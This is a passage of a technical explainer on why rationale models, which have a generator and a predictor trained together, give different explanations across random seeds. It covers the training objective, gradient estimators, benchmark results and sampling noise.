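# Why jointly trained rationale models give different explanations from one training run to the next

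## How a rationale model is trained and what counts as instability

A rationale model is a text classifier that shows which words it based each prediction on. It has two neural networks, a generator and a predictor. The generator reads the whole text and picks a short part of it, called the rationale. The predictor receives only the rationale and predicts the label, which might be a star rating or a verdict on whether a claim is true. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design with fields like medicine in mind, where people need to check the basis of a prediction before acting on it.

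This design is appealing because the predictor receives only the words in the rationale, so its prediction must be based on them. The training data contain a label for each whole text but none for individual words, so the generator has to learn which words to select through joint training with the predictor. Since 2020, researchers have reported that retraining the same model with a different seed (the number that fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and other random choices) can change its accuracy, make the generator select everything or nothing, or move the rationale to different words.

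### The objective

In one example from the 2016 paper, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look and mentions "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as well as its aroma and carbonation. A good generator keeps that phrase for the look rating and drops the remarks on aroma. It selects words with a mask, which has a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word dropped. The generator gives each word a probability of being kept, and training draws masks at random from those probabilities.

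Lei and colleagues train both networks to minimise one quantity:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\,\theta_g}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{gen}(x)}\Big[\ \|\mathrm{enc}(z,x)-y\|_2^2\ +\ \lambda_1\|z\|\ +\ \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|\ \Big]$$

Here *D* is the training set, *x* is a text and *y* is its correct label, with ratings scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The mask is *z*, and *z*ₜ is its entry for word *t*. The generator's probability distribution over masks is gen(*x*), and 𝔼 is the average over masks drawn from it. The prediction from the kept words is enc(*z*, *x*), short for "encoder", the 2016 paper's word for the predictor. The predictor's weights are θₑ and the generator's are θ_g.

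The first term inside the brackets is the squared prediction error. The second counts the selected words. The third counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, so it is larger when the selection is more fragmented. The researcher chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set the penalties for each selected word and each switch.

On the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. The penalty for selecting one unbroken phrase of 20 words in the middle of a review is then 20λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 24λ₁, while the penalty for 20 scattered words is 20λ₁ + 40λ₂ = 100λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, the middle of the three values they tried, the penalty for the phrase is about 0.007. Their best model using the full text had a mean squared error of 0.0087. The penalties are therefore about as large as the prediction error, and a modest change in λ₁ can shift the balance between them.

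The penalties are necessary. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) points out that without them, nothing prevents the generator from selecting the whole text, which turns the model back into an ordinary classifier. If the penalties are set too high, the mask with the lowest loss is an empty one. The formula rewards a selection that is short, unbroken and good enough for the predictor, whether or not a human would pick the same words.

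### Getting a gradient past a zero-or-one choice

To train a neural network, a program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor because its output changes smoothly with its weights when the mask is held fixed.

This method fails for the generator. Suppose a small change in its weights raises the probability of selecting the word "ruby" from 0.60 to 0.61. In any one draw the word is either in or out, and the change almost always leaves the drawn mask the same. The loss then stays the same too, so the gradient is zero. In the rare draw where the word does flip, the loss jumps, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. Averaging over every possible mask would avoid the need to draw one, but a text of *n* words has 2ⁿ masks, which is about 4 × 10⁴³ for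 a beer review of average length (145 words).

The 2016 paper gets round this with the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. It rests on an identity:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_g}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z\mid x)}{\partial\theta_g}\Big]$$

The cost is the whole bracket from the objective, and *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the generator gives to mask *z*. We now differentiate that probability, which is smooth, instead of the mask. In practice, the program draws a few masks, computes the cost of each, and shifts probability from higher-cost masks to lower-cost ones. The estimate is noisy because the program draws only a few of the 10⁴³ possible masks.

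Later papers mostly try to get a better-behaved gradient:

- Gumbel-Softmax, which Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, use, adds random noise to the generator's scores and squashes the result to a value between 0 and 1, so the mask is only approximately binary but has a gradient.
- HardKuma, the proposal of Bastings and colleagues, draws each mask entry from a distribution that often lands on exactly 0 or exactly 1 and is continuous in between.
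- The straight-through estimator, which Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, mention as an alternative to REINFORCE, makes a hard choice when it computes the prediction and treats that choice as smooth when it computes the gradient.
- Sparse attention involves no drawing at all: it spreads a fixed total weight over the words in such a way that many of them get exactly zero.
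- SPECTRA, the method of Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, also avoids drawing and solves a small optimisation problem for each text, with a hard cap on the share of words selected.
- FRESH, from Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, gives up on joint training and trains the part that selects and the part that predicts one after the other.

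Most of these methods use randomness only during training. A finished model then gives the same rationale every time it receives the same text, so when two models trained with the same setup give different rationales for that text, the difference arose in training.

### The data and the score

Six datasets recur in this literature. One is BeerAdvocate, which holds about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance, smell and palate. These ratings tend to rise and fall together (the average correlation between aspects is 63.5%), so a model could predict the appearance rating from remarks about taste. Lei and colleagues therefore selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings are less correlated. They tested on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence covers.

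Guerreiro and Martins use the hotel reviews in the same way, with the ratings for location. They train on 12,000 reviews and test on 200, using the split from *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Human annotators marked about 10% of the text as relevant.

The other four come from ERASER (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales. It puts seven existing datasets into a common format, each with the passages that human annotators marked as evidence for the label. In the table, a token is a word or a punctuation mark.

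| Dataset | What the model must decide | Labelled examples | Average length in tokens | Share of text marked (training set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about the passage true? | 32,091 | 303 | 17.4% |
| FEVER | Does the source text support or refute the claim? | 110,190 | 327 | 20.0% |
| Movies | Is the review positive or negative? | 2,000 | 774 | 9.4% |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment in a clinical trial raise, lower or not change an outcome? | 9,889 | 4,761 | 1.3% |

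The table's figures for Movies and Evidence Inference depend on which annotations and texts are used. The original Movies annotators did not try to mark all the evidence. When DeYoung and colleagues had 50 validation reviews marked exhaustively, the marked share was 19%, compared with about 7% for the validation set under the original marking. Jain and colleagues use only the abstracts in Evidence Inference, which cuts the average text to 349 tokens and raises the marked share to 10%. Two papers' scores on Evidence Inference can therefore be based on very different texts.

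The usual measure of a rationale's quality is token F1, its overlap with the human-marked words. Precision is the share of the selected words that the annotators also marked. Recall is the share of the marked words that the model selected. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

$$F_1=\frac{2\times(\text{words both selected and marked})}{(\text{words selected})+(\text{words marked})}$$

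Token F1 runs from 0 to 1, but human annotators averaged 0.75 on MultiRC, 0.80 on Movies and 0.87 on FEVER when DeYoung and colleagues scored them against the reference marking. A generator that selects nothing scores 0. One that selects every token in a typical MultiRC passage scores about 0.30, because it has perfect recall and a precision of 0.174, even though it hasn't separated the rationale from the rest of the text.

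The 2016 results report only precision (96% for appearance, with 14% of the text selected). A model can get high precision by selecting a few words that are likely to be correct and missing the rest, so those figures aren't comparable to later token F1 scores.

### Four symptoms

Papers describe rationale models as "unstable", "brittle" or "high-variance", and these words cover at least four different things. (They can also cover a fifth that has nothing to do with retraining. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) reports that around 30% of small edits to the input changed the rationale of an already trained model, even though the prediction stayed the same.)

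The crudest form of instability is collapse, where the run ends with the generator selecting the whole text or none of it. Carton and colleagues describe the generator as "often collapsing to all-0 or all-1 output", and Brinner and Zarrieß still listed the problem in 2025. Collapse may not be visible in the task score. On MultiRC, DeYoung and colleagues trained the 2016 design from labels alone and got a task score of 0.648, compared with 0.655 for a version that also learned from the human-marked words. The label-only version had a token F1 of 0.000, and they flagged its rationale training as degenerate.

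Collapse can also be hidden in a results table. Jain and colleagues found that the jointly trained models they compared against tended to select all of the text or none of it. For a fair comparison, they cut every rationale to a fixed length at test time, keeping either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken span. Guerreiro and Martins do the same for several of their baselines. This is a sensible way to compare task scores, but a generator whose own mask covers the entire text now yields a 20% rationale like any other, so readers can't tell from the table that it collapsed.

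Another symptom is spread in task accuracy, where runs that differ only in the seed predict the label more or less well. This is the easiest symptom to measure, since it needs no human-marked words, but it is also the least directly related to the explanation. Jain and colleagues give the lowest and highest task score over five seeds. In *Interactive Rationale Extraction for Text Classification*, Dai, Kim and Goebel worry that the rationales a model identifies vary widely, but the ranges they report over seeds are ranges of accuracy.

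Spread in token F1 is a more direct measure of instability because it is based on the selected words. Guerreiro and Martins's paper is unusually useful here because it reports this spread over five seeds, in a separate table from the task scores and rationale sizes.

None of those tables compares one run's rationale with another's. Span agreement does this by measuring the overlap between the words that two separately trained models select from the same text. Researchers can calculate it with the token F1 formula, using one model's rationale in place of the human one. They need no annotators, only the outputs of runs they have already trained. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022) reports a similar check for explanations that are short logical rules instead of selected words. Over five seeds on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, explanations from different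 seeds shared 90% of their components on average, and 71% were identical.

The four symptoms do not have to appear together, and collapse can even raise span agreement. Dai and colleagues observe that when extreme settings drive two models to select almost the whole text or no words, their rationales are identical. High agreement between runs is therefore a good sign only if the runs have not collapsed.

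### Why equal scores do not show equal explanations

Two training runs can have the same token F1 even if their rationales have no words in common. Suppose the human rationale for a review has 20 words. Run A selects the first 10 of them and 10 words from elsewhere in the review. Run B selects the last 10 and 10 words that are in neither the human rationale nor run A's selection. Precision and recall are both 10/20 for each run, so token F1 is 0.5 for both, and a table with one row per seed would show no spread. Yet someone who read both rationales would see two different explanations of the same prediction.

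They *might* have all 20 words in common, of course. The scores fit either case and everything in between.

Higher scores narrow the range of possible agreement between runs. If each run gets 15 of the 20 human words right, the two must share at least 10 of them, because 15 + 15 is 10 more than 20. If each gets 18 right, they must share at least 16. In general, when all the rationales have the same length and both runs score *F*, their span agreement is at least 2*F* − 1, which guarantees nothing when *F* is 0.5 or below. In the comparison by Guerreiro and Martins, the best average token F1 was 0.61 on the beer reviews and 0.52 on the hotel reviews, so even the best methods scored close to that threshold.

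A wide spread in token F1 does prove that the explanations differ, because two runs that score 0.9 and 0.2 on the same text cannot have selected the same words. A difference in task accuracy doesn't prove this, since two predictors can receive identical rationales and still differ in accuracy.

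## What repeated training runs have shown

In 2020, two groups each trained their models from several random seeds and reported how much the results varied. Jain and colleagues compared jointly trained rationale models with FRESH, their pipeline of separately trained parts. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) tested a model that selects whole sentences and draws no random masks. Both groups found that some seeds produced far worse models than others. Neither compared what models trained from different seeds select from the same text, and there is much less evidence on that question.

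### How FRESH works

FRESH replaces joint training with three steps. Jain and colleagues first train BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text, to predict the label from the whole input text. They use this model only to score each word's importance. One version takes the score from attention, the weight that BERT places on each word when it forms its summary of the text. Another takes it from the gradient, which measures how strongly the output depends on the word.

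A simple rule then keeps a fixed number of words, either the highest-scoring ones or the highest-scoring unbroken span. Finally, a new BERT classifier learns to predict the label from these rationales alone.

This classifier receives only the selected text, so FRESH gives the same guarantee as the 2016 design. The importance scores may not accurately explain how the first model reached its prediction, but FRESH doesn't use that prediction. The classifier also doesn't influence the selection, so FRESH doesn't need to pass a gradient through a zero-or-one choice, and it has no λ₁ or λ₂ to set.

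### Five seeds on five datasets

Jain and colleagues ran their comparison on Evidence Inference, Movies, MultiRC and two datasets of much shorter texts. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has 9,613 sentences, averaging 17 tokens, to classify as positive or negative. AGNews has 127,600 news articles, averaging 30 tokens, to sort into four topics.

The researchers rebuilt the 2016 design and HardKuma on BERT so that every method had equally strong networks. They also softened the 2016 design's length penalty so that it applied only to words beyond a target length. They then trained each model with five seeds, keeping the settings fixed. A separate 20-run search varied those settings.

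The table gives their scores for predicting the label when the rationale is one unbroken span. Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. Brackets contain the lowest and highest scores from the five runs.

| Dataset (share of text kept) | BERT on full text | 2016 design | HardKuma | FRESH, attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.71 (0.49–0.83) | 0.60 (0.58–0.62) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
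| AGNews (20%) | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 0.77 (0.18–0.78) | 0.88 (0.88–0.89) |
| Evidence Inference (10%) | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.45 (0.40–0.49) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Movies (30%) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.83 (0.80–0.92) | not given | 0.93 (0.90–0.94) |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) | 0.62 (0.62–0.64) | 0.41 (0.30–0.50) | 0.63 (0.60–0.62) |

The most striking row is SST, where the worst run of the 2016 design scored 0.49, about what random guessing would get with two labels, while its best run beat every FRESH run. When the rationale is the top-scoring words instead of a span, the 2016 design averages 0.74, with a range of 0.47 to 0.84. Without the worst of those five runs, its average is about 0.81, the same as FRESH, so one bad run accounts for almost all of the difference.

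On Evidence Inference, by contrast, the best run of the 2016 design (0.56) scored below the worst run of FRESH (0.59), so seed variation can't explain the gap. FRESH also had the wider range, 0.14 against 0.11. Its range narrowed to 0.06 with gradient scores or with top-scoring words, but even BERT on the full text varied by 0.05. Scores therefore vary between runs even without joint training, at least on a small dataset where the model may keep only a tenth of the text.

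On AGNews and MultiRC, the 2016 design's scores were fairly stable across runs, so most of the evidence that FRESH varies less comes from SST and Movies. A narrow range also doesn't mean that a model performs well. On SST, FRESH with gradient scores and contiguous spans stayed between 0.69 and 0.72, but its average of 0.70 was no better than that of the joint model, whose scores varied widely.

Some of the printed figures cannot be right. HardKuma's entry for AGNews is a mean of 0.77 with a range of 0.18 to 0.78. If one of five runs scored 0.18 and none scored above 0.78, the mean can be at most

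$$\frac{0.18+4\times 0.78}{5}=0.66$$

The entry for top-scoring words has the same problem: its printed mean is 0.72, but the highest possible mean is 0.68. Both entries would make sense as medians, or as means that leave out the failed run, but Jain and colleagues call them means. Neither reading explains the FRESH entry for MultiRC, whose mean of 0.63 lies outside its own range. The safest conclusion from the AGNews entries is that at least one HardKuma run failed badly, since random guessing among four equally common topics would score about 0.25.

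### What the fixed length does to the scores

Because of collapse, Jain and colleagues cut every rationale used for these scores to a fixed length at test time. This affects the joint models and FRESH differently.

When a generator trained on SST collapses to selecting every token, its predictor learns from whole sentences of about 17 tokens. At test time, the rationale is cut to about three tokens. The generator never had to learn which three matter most, so its choice may be close to arbitrary. The cut lowers the run's score. Without it, the run would have scored near 0.90, about as well as BERT on the full text, despite having a useless rationale. FRESH's classifier avoids this mismatch because it trains on three-token rationales.

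A run that collapsed to selecting nothing would score badly either way, since its predictor never learned to use words. The 0.49 on SST could come from either kind of collapse, or from a generator that selected a sensible number of unhelpful words. The spread in the table therefore reflects both how differently the runs trained and how well each one performed at a length it hadn't trained on.

This treatment may have hurt HardKuma's results most. Guerreiro and Martins tuned it carefully and let it choose words by its own test-time rule, which they found "critical to achieve good performance". Their version averaged 0.80 on SST, against 0.60 here, but because both the tuning and the rule changed, the gap can't be attributed to either alone. The 2016 design, however, also collapsed in their experiments, and they had to keep the cut.

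### A model that draws no masks

Glockner and colleagues avoid sampling. They split the document into sentences and pair each sentence with the claim (in FEVER) or with the question and proposed answer (in MultiRC). BERT predicts the label from each pair separately. They also include a candidate that has the claim or question but no sentence, because some examples can be solved without the document.

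For each candidate *i*, the network produces a prediction loss ℓᵢ and a confidence *c*ᵢ, which is its score for the label it favours. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

The weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to the most confident candidate. When τ is 1, two candidates with confidences 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The network can lower the weighted sum by assigning high confidence to sentences that reveal the label and low confidence to the rest. At test time, the most confident candidate becomes the rationale and supplies the prediction.

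Here one network both selects and predicts, unlike in rationale models with a separate generator and predictor. Like those models, it learns its selections from whole-text labels alone. Every candidate contributes to every training step, so no sampled mask adds noise to the gradient.

It still depended heavily on the seed. These are the three runs on MultiRC:

| Run | Accuracy | Selected sentences that annotators had marked | Correct answer and a marked sentence |
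|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 53.1% | 37.1% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 50.7% | 32.8% |

Three runs of ordinary BERT on the full text had accuracies of 69.0%, 68.4% and 65.5%, so run 2 is well outside normal variation. Glockner and colleagues suggest that an unlucky initialisation let the model settle on arbitrary features. They do not report what it selected, but its 0.0% precision is far below what random selection would give. According to Jain and colleagues, annotators marked 18% of the text in MultiRC, so a model choosing sentences at random would pick a marked one about one time in six. Over the 4,848 test examples, a precision that rounds to 0.0% means that run 2 picked at most two marked sentences.

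The most likely explanation is that run 2 almost always chose the candidate with no sentence, which can never match a marked sentence. Its accuracy of 61.3% is consistent with this. Always giving the more common answer gets 57.2%, and a model that reads only the question and answer could plausibly gain the rest from hints in their wording. If so, the run collapsed to an empty rationale even though its training involved no random mask.

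The paper's main results table reports the precision of these three runs as 34.6 ± 24.5, but no run was close to 34.6. Two were within three points of each other and one had failed completely, which a reader could not tell from the mean and standard deviation. Glockner and colleagues later replaced the failed run with one using a fourth seed, which reached a macro F1 of 0.676, in line with the two good runs. Four runs are too few to estimate how often training fails this way.

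### What human-marked sentences change

Glockner and colleagues also trained versions that received the human-marked sentences as an extra training signal. The next table compares the two versions over three seeds each. Rationale F1 works like token F1 but counts sentences instead of words. The ± values show one standard deviation.

| Dataset | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, with marked sentences | Rationale F1, labels only | Rationale F1, with marked sentences |
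|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.1% ± 0.8 | 90.7% ± 0.7 | 0.797 ± 0.043 | 0.919 ± 0.001 |
| MultiRC | 66.8% ± 3.8 | 69.1% ± 1.3 | 0.214 ± 0.151 | 0.461 ± 0.006 |
| Movies | 60.6% ± 7.4 | 85.8% ± 3.5 | 0.404 ± 0.101 | 0.726 ± 0.009 |

On FEVER, the runs trained only on labels have almost the same accuracy, but their rationale scores vary about five times as much as their accuracies do. Training would therefore look stable to anyone who checked only accuracy.

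The Movies dataset is a special case because a review usually praises some things and criticises others, so a single sentence often points to the wrong overall verdict. On the validation reviews, the label-only models identified 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones. Glockner and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't suit this kind of text, a problem that changing the random seed would not fix.

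When models are trained with the marked sentences, the spread in rationale F1 nearly disappears on all three datasets, as expected, because every run has the same target for its selections. On FEVER and MultiRC, the labels alone only loosely determine what the model selects, and it can predict the labels well without a more definite target. On MultiRC, the best label-only run (69.9%) was more accurate than the average run with marked sentences (69.1%).

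Glockner and colleagues consider the less stable, label-only rationales more trustworthy, because the model selected those sentences only because they helped it predict the label. A model that also learns to imitate annotators may select a sentence because people marked it.

Marked words didn't have the same steadying effect on the 2016 design. When Jain and colleagues added them to its training, its task score on Evidence Inference rose considerably but still varied between runs. They made no difference on MultiRC.

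### Do different seeds select different words?

All of these figures are averages over many texts. Jain and colleagues don't report any measure of the rationales themselves for each seed. They showed people rationales from only the best models of each kind, on 100 texts per dataset. On MultiRC, people who saw the 2016 design's unbroken spans judged 57% of the answers correctly, compared with 65% for people who saw random spans.

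Glockner and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. On FEVER, their best label-only model and their best model trained with marked sentences predicted the same label in 93.8% of cases, and in 86% of those they selected the same sentence. This agreement is high, but the two models had different training signals, and comparing only the best of each excludes any failed runs. Agreement is also easier on FEVER because one sentence is enough evidence for nearly every claim.

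The best evidence that seeds change the selection comes from a master's thesis. Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, trained a rationale model on FEVER with seven seeds for each of two rationale lengths, 10% and 20% of the input. The generator and the predictor were both BERT models, and training sampled the masks with Gumbel-Softmax. The input was the claim followed by the Wikipedia text, and Holvoet recorded how much of the claim each run kept in its rationale. Five of the seeds appear at both lengths:

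| Seed | Share of claim kept at 10% (validation accuracy) | Share of claim kept at 20% (validation accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 69% (0.81) | 70% (0.87) |
| 10 | 87% (0.86) | 93% (0.88) |
| 11 | 2% (0.85) | 94% (0.86) |
| 12 | 27% (0.82) | 42% (0.87) |
| 15 | 90% (0.87) | 4% (0.86) |

At 20%, seeds 11 and 15 have the same validation accuracy, yet one keeps nearly all of the claim and the other keeps nearly none, so the two runs must be selecting different words. At 10%, the seed that kept more of the claim keeps less of it than the other, so a good seed at one setting does not carry over to another.

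The difference matters because nobody can tell whether a text supports a claim without knowing the claim. A classifier that Holvoet trained on the Wikipedia texts alone got only 56% on the test set. Holvoet also gave each run's rationales to a separate BERT model trained on full inputs. That model scored 0.82 on the rationales from seed 11 and 0.49, no better than guessing, on those from seed 15. Seed 15's own predictor scored 0.77 on the test set, apparently by using a signal in the selection that the BERT model could not use.

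Holvoet found a similar pattern on MultiRC, where models trained with three different seeds kept 17%, 19% and 69% of the question and answer. Their validation accuracies were only 0.59 to 0.61, though, so none of them had learned much.

Even this evidence is indirect. The share of the claim that a run keeps is an average over texts and covers only part of the rationale. Two runs that treat the claim in opposite ways might still agree on many words from the Wikipedia text, and two runs that each keep 42% of the claim might keep different words.

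No published study seems to have trained a joint rationale model from several seeds and measured how much the rationales overlap on each text. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* compares selected words directly, but within one trained model, before and after a small edit to the text. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) measures agreement between three seeds, but on the predicted labels. The claim that retraining a rationale model gives wildly different rationales is therefore an inference from scores and from figures like Holvoet's. It is probably true of some runs, but nobody has measured how common it is among runs that haven't collapsed.

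### Evidence from ordinary classifiers

Researchers have compared explanations across training runs for ordinary text classifiers, using methods that score the importance of each word after training. They usually take the highest-scoring quarter of the words from each of two models and compute the Jaccard score, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two equally long lists that share half their words score 0.33, while two random quarters of a long text would score about 0.14.

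*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) gives an example from two models that differ only in their initial weights. Both classified a sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but their top six tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common, a Jaccard score of 0.20. One model's list included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while the other's included "heart" and "suspense". On another film review, the two models had exactly the same top words.

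*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports scores for every pair among four initialisations. They range from 0.33 to 0.44 for a baseline that ranks words by attention, and from 0.41 to 0.56 for a training method meant to make explanations more faithful. The baseline's scores mean that two models share roughly 50% to 60% of their top words. FRESH also picks words by the attention scores of a trained BERT model, so its rationales on SST could easily differ in many of their words from seed to seed, even though its task scores are steady.

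Other results point towards more agreement. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (2020) trained ten question-answering models with different seeds and cut each question down to the fewest words that left a model's answer unchanged. Across 2,000 questions and five pairs of models, the words left for the two models in a pair overlapped far more than random words from the same questions. The data can therefore lead separately trained models to similar sets of words, even when several different sets would preserve the answer.

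How similar explanations are across training runs also depends on the method used to score the words. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random initial weights, and its own scoring method, ALTI, gave more similar explanations across them than gradient-based methods did. Some of the disagreement in such studies may therefore come from the scoring method rather than the models. In a rationale model, the mask itself is the explanation, so these overlap figures are at best a point of comparison for it.

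The design of *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) would transfer well to rationale models. It fine-tunes 200 classifiers that differ only in the seed, keeps those whose accuracies do not differ significantly, and compares their word scores only on texts where all of them predict the same label. Differences in the explanations then can't come from some models being less accurate or predicting a different label. For rationale models, the comparison would also have to exclude collapsed runs.

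## Noise from sampling masks as the cause

The most common explanation for unstable rationale models is that the generator learns from too few sampled masks. Two runs with different seeds sample different masks, so their generators receive different updates.

Lei and colleagues raised the problem when they introduced the design, noting that the space of possible rationales is potentially large. They suggested variance reduction to make training more stable but did not try it. Jain and colleagues also blame the size of that space for the high variance of this kind of training. Guerreiro and Martins go further, arguing that sampled gradients and the penalties on the mask together produce "brittle and fragile" models whose results vary from run to run. They propose using exact gradients to fix this.

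These papers use "variance" to mean both noise in the gradient within one run and spread in the scores across runs. Jain and colleagues offer the ranges of scores across their five seeds as a demonstration of gradient noise, but neither they nor Guerreiro and Martins measure that noise itself. Attributing the differences between runs to noise therefore requires showing both that the gradient is noisy enough to matter and that the noise still affects the finished model.

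### Deriving the estimator

Take a single text and hold the predictor fixed. The average cost is a sum over all masks, each weighted by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{cost}(z)]=\sum_z p(z)\,\mathrm{cost}(z)$$

Only *p*(*z*) depends on the generator's weights θ_g, so the gradient is

$$\sum_z \mathrm{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial p(z)}{\partial\theta_g}$$

This sum has 2ⁿ terms, and because it no longer weights each term by *p*(*z*), drawing masks from the generator can't approximate it. Multiplying and dividing each term by *p*(*z*) puts the weights back:

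$$\sum_z p(z)\,\mathrm{cost}(z)\,\frac{1}{p(z)}\frac{\partial p(z)}{\partial\theta_g}=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\mathrm{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial\log p(z)}{\partial\theta_g}\Big]$$

The last step uses the rule that the derivative of log *p* is the derivative of *p* divided by *p*. The result is an average over masks that the generator draws, so the program can estimate it by drawing *K* masks and averaging the bracket over them. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, and its standard deviation is proportional to 1/√*K*. Lei and colleagues call the gradient doubly stochastic, because the program also picks the texts for each update at random.

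The formula simplifies if the generator decides on each word independently. Each word has a logit, a score that the generator converts into a selection probability *p*. The derivative of the mask's log-probability with respect to this logit is 1 − *p* if the draw keeps the word and −*p* if it drops the word. The gradient estimate for the word is this derivative times the loss for the whole mask. That loss is the same for every word in the text, whether or not the word affected it.

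### One word, with and without a baseline

Suppose the text has one word, which the generator selects with probability 0.5. The loss is 0.2 with the word and 0.7 without it.

| Draw | Loss | Derivative of log-probability | Estimate | Estimate after subtracting 0.45 from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word kept | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.125 |
| Word dropped | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.125 |

The two draws are equally likely, so the estimate has a mean of −0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.225. The mean is correct because training moves the logit against the gradient, so a negative gradient makes the helpful word more likely to be selected. But half of the draws give +0.10, which makes the word less likely to be selected even though it lowered the loss. This happens because each estimate depends on the size of the loss in a single draw, without comparing the 0.2 to the 0.7 from the other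 draw.

The last column shows the standard remedy, a baseline. Subtracting 0.45, the average loss, makes both draws give exactly the right answer. As *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains, subtracting a constant never biases the estimate, because the derivative of the log-probability averages to zero. (The probabilities of all masks always add up to 1, so the sum of their derivatives is 0.)

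The average loss is the ideal baseline only when the selection probability is 0.5. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for the baseline with the least variance, which weights each outcome's loss by the squared derivative of its log-probability. If the generator selects the word with probability 0.9, this baseline is 0.65, while the average loss is 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 instead gives gradient estimates with a standard deviation of 0.12, when the true gradient is only −0.045.

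### Why a baseline is not enough for a long text

In a full review, suppose the word again has a selection probability of 0.5. Keeping it lowers the loss by 0.02, while the choice of the other words changes the loss with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true gradient has a size of 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, but the noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is 30 times as large. Subtracting a baseline for the whole text removes the average loss but not this variation between masks.

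Averaging over *K* masks divides the noise by √*K*, so the noise falls to the size of the signal only after 30² = 900 masks. If the noise is roughly normal, the estimate would point the wrong way 49% of the time with a single mask and still about one time in six with 900.

The figure of 900 masks depends on how much the words' effects differ. If every other word had the same effect as this one, the number of masks needed would equal the number of other words, which is 144 for an average beer review. But a single other word that changes the loss by 0.6 is enough to produce the standard deviation of 0.3. The effect of a word is therefore hardest to learn when it is small and other words in the same text have large effects.

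Some of this noise is avoidable. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* recommends removing any part of the cost that a parameter can't influence before multiplying. The penalty for the number of selected words needs no sampling when the generator decides on each word independently, because its average is then λ₁ times the sum of the selection probabilities. Bastings and colleagues use this exact calculation for their length penalty, while Lei and colleagues leave the penalty in the sampled cost. The prediction error depends on all the selected words together, so it can't be calculated this way.

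The same difficulty arises in training image generators, where *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) calls the variance of the score-function estimator prohibitive for outputs of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

There is good reason to doubt that the noise is this damaging in practice, because a generator uses the same weights to set the probability of selecting "ruby" in every review that contains it, rather than learning about each occurrence separately. If the word occurs in 1% of 80,000 reviews, a single pass through the data with one mask per review gives about 800 draws. Noise on this scale would slow training but not prevent it.

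The published results are consistent with this. Lei and colleagues report poor rationales in the early passes through the data and precise ones a few passes later. Bastings and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 design, still with the score-function estimator, and got nearly the same precision on all three aspects of the beer reviews: 94.8% against the original 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% in both cases for smell, and 80.5% against 80.2% for palate. Both groups tuned their models and chose among them by validation loss, so these figures would not include failed runs, but they do show that the noise doesn't ruin every run.

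### How early noise could become a lasting difference

Averaging may eventually overcome the noise. In that case, the noise can explain differences between finished models only if early mistakes are hard to undo, and a property of the score-function estimator makes them hard to undo.

Suppose a model is trained with many different seeds, the weak word from the last example starts with a 0.5 probability of being selected, and each update uses one mask. The signal grows in proportion to the number of updates, but the noise grows only with the square root of that number. This helpful word would be less likely to be selected than at the start in about 37% of runs after 100 updates, and in about 16% after 900. These figures assume that the probability stays near 0.5, where learning is fastest.

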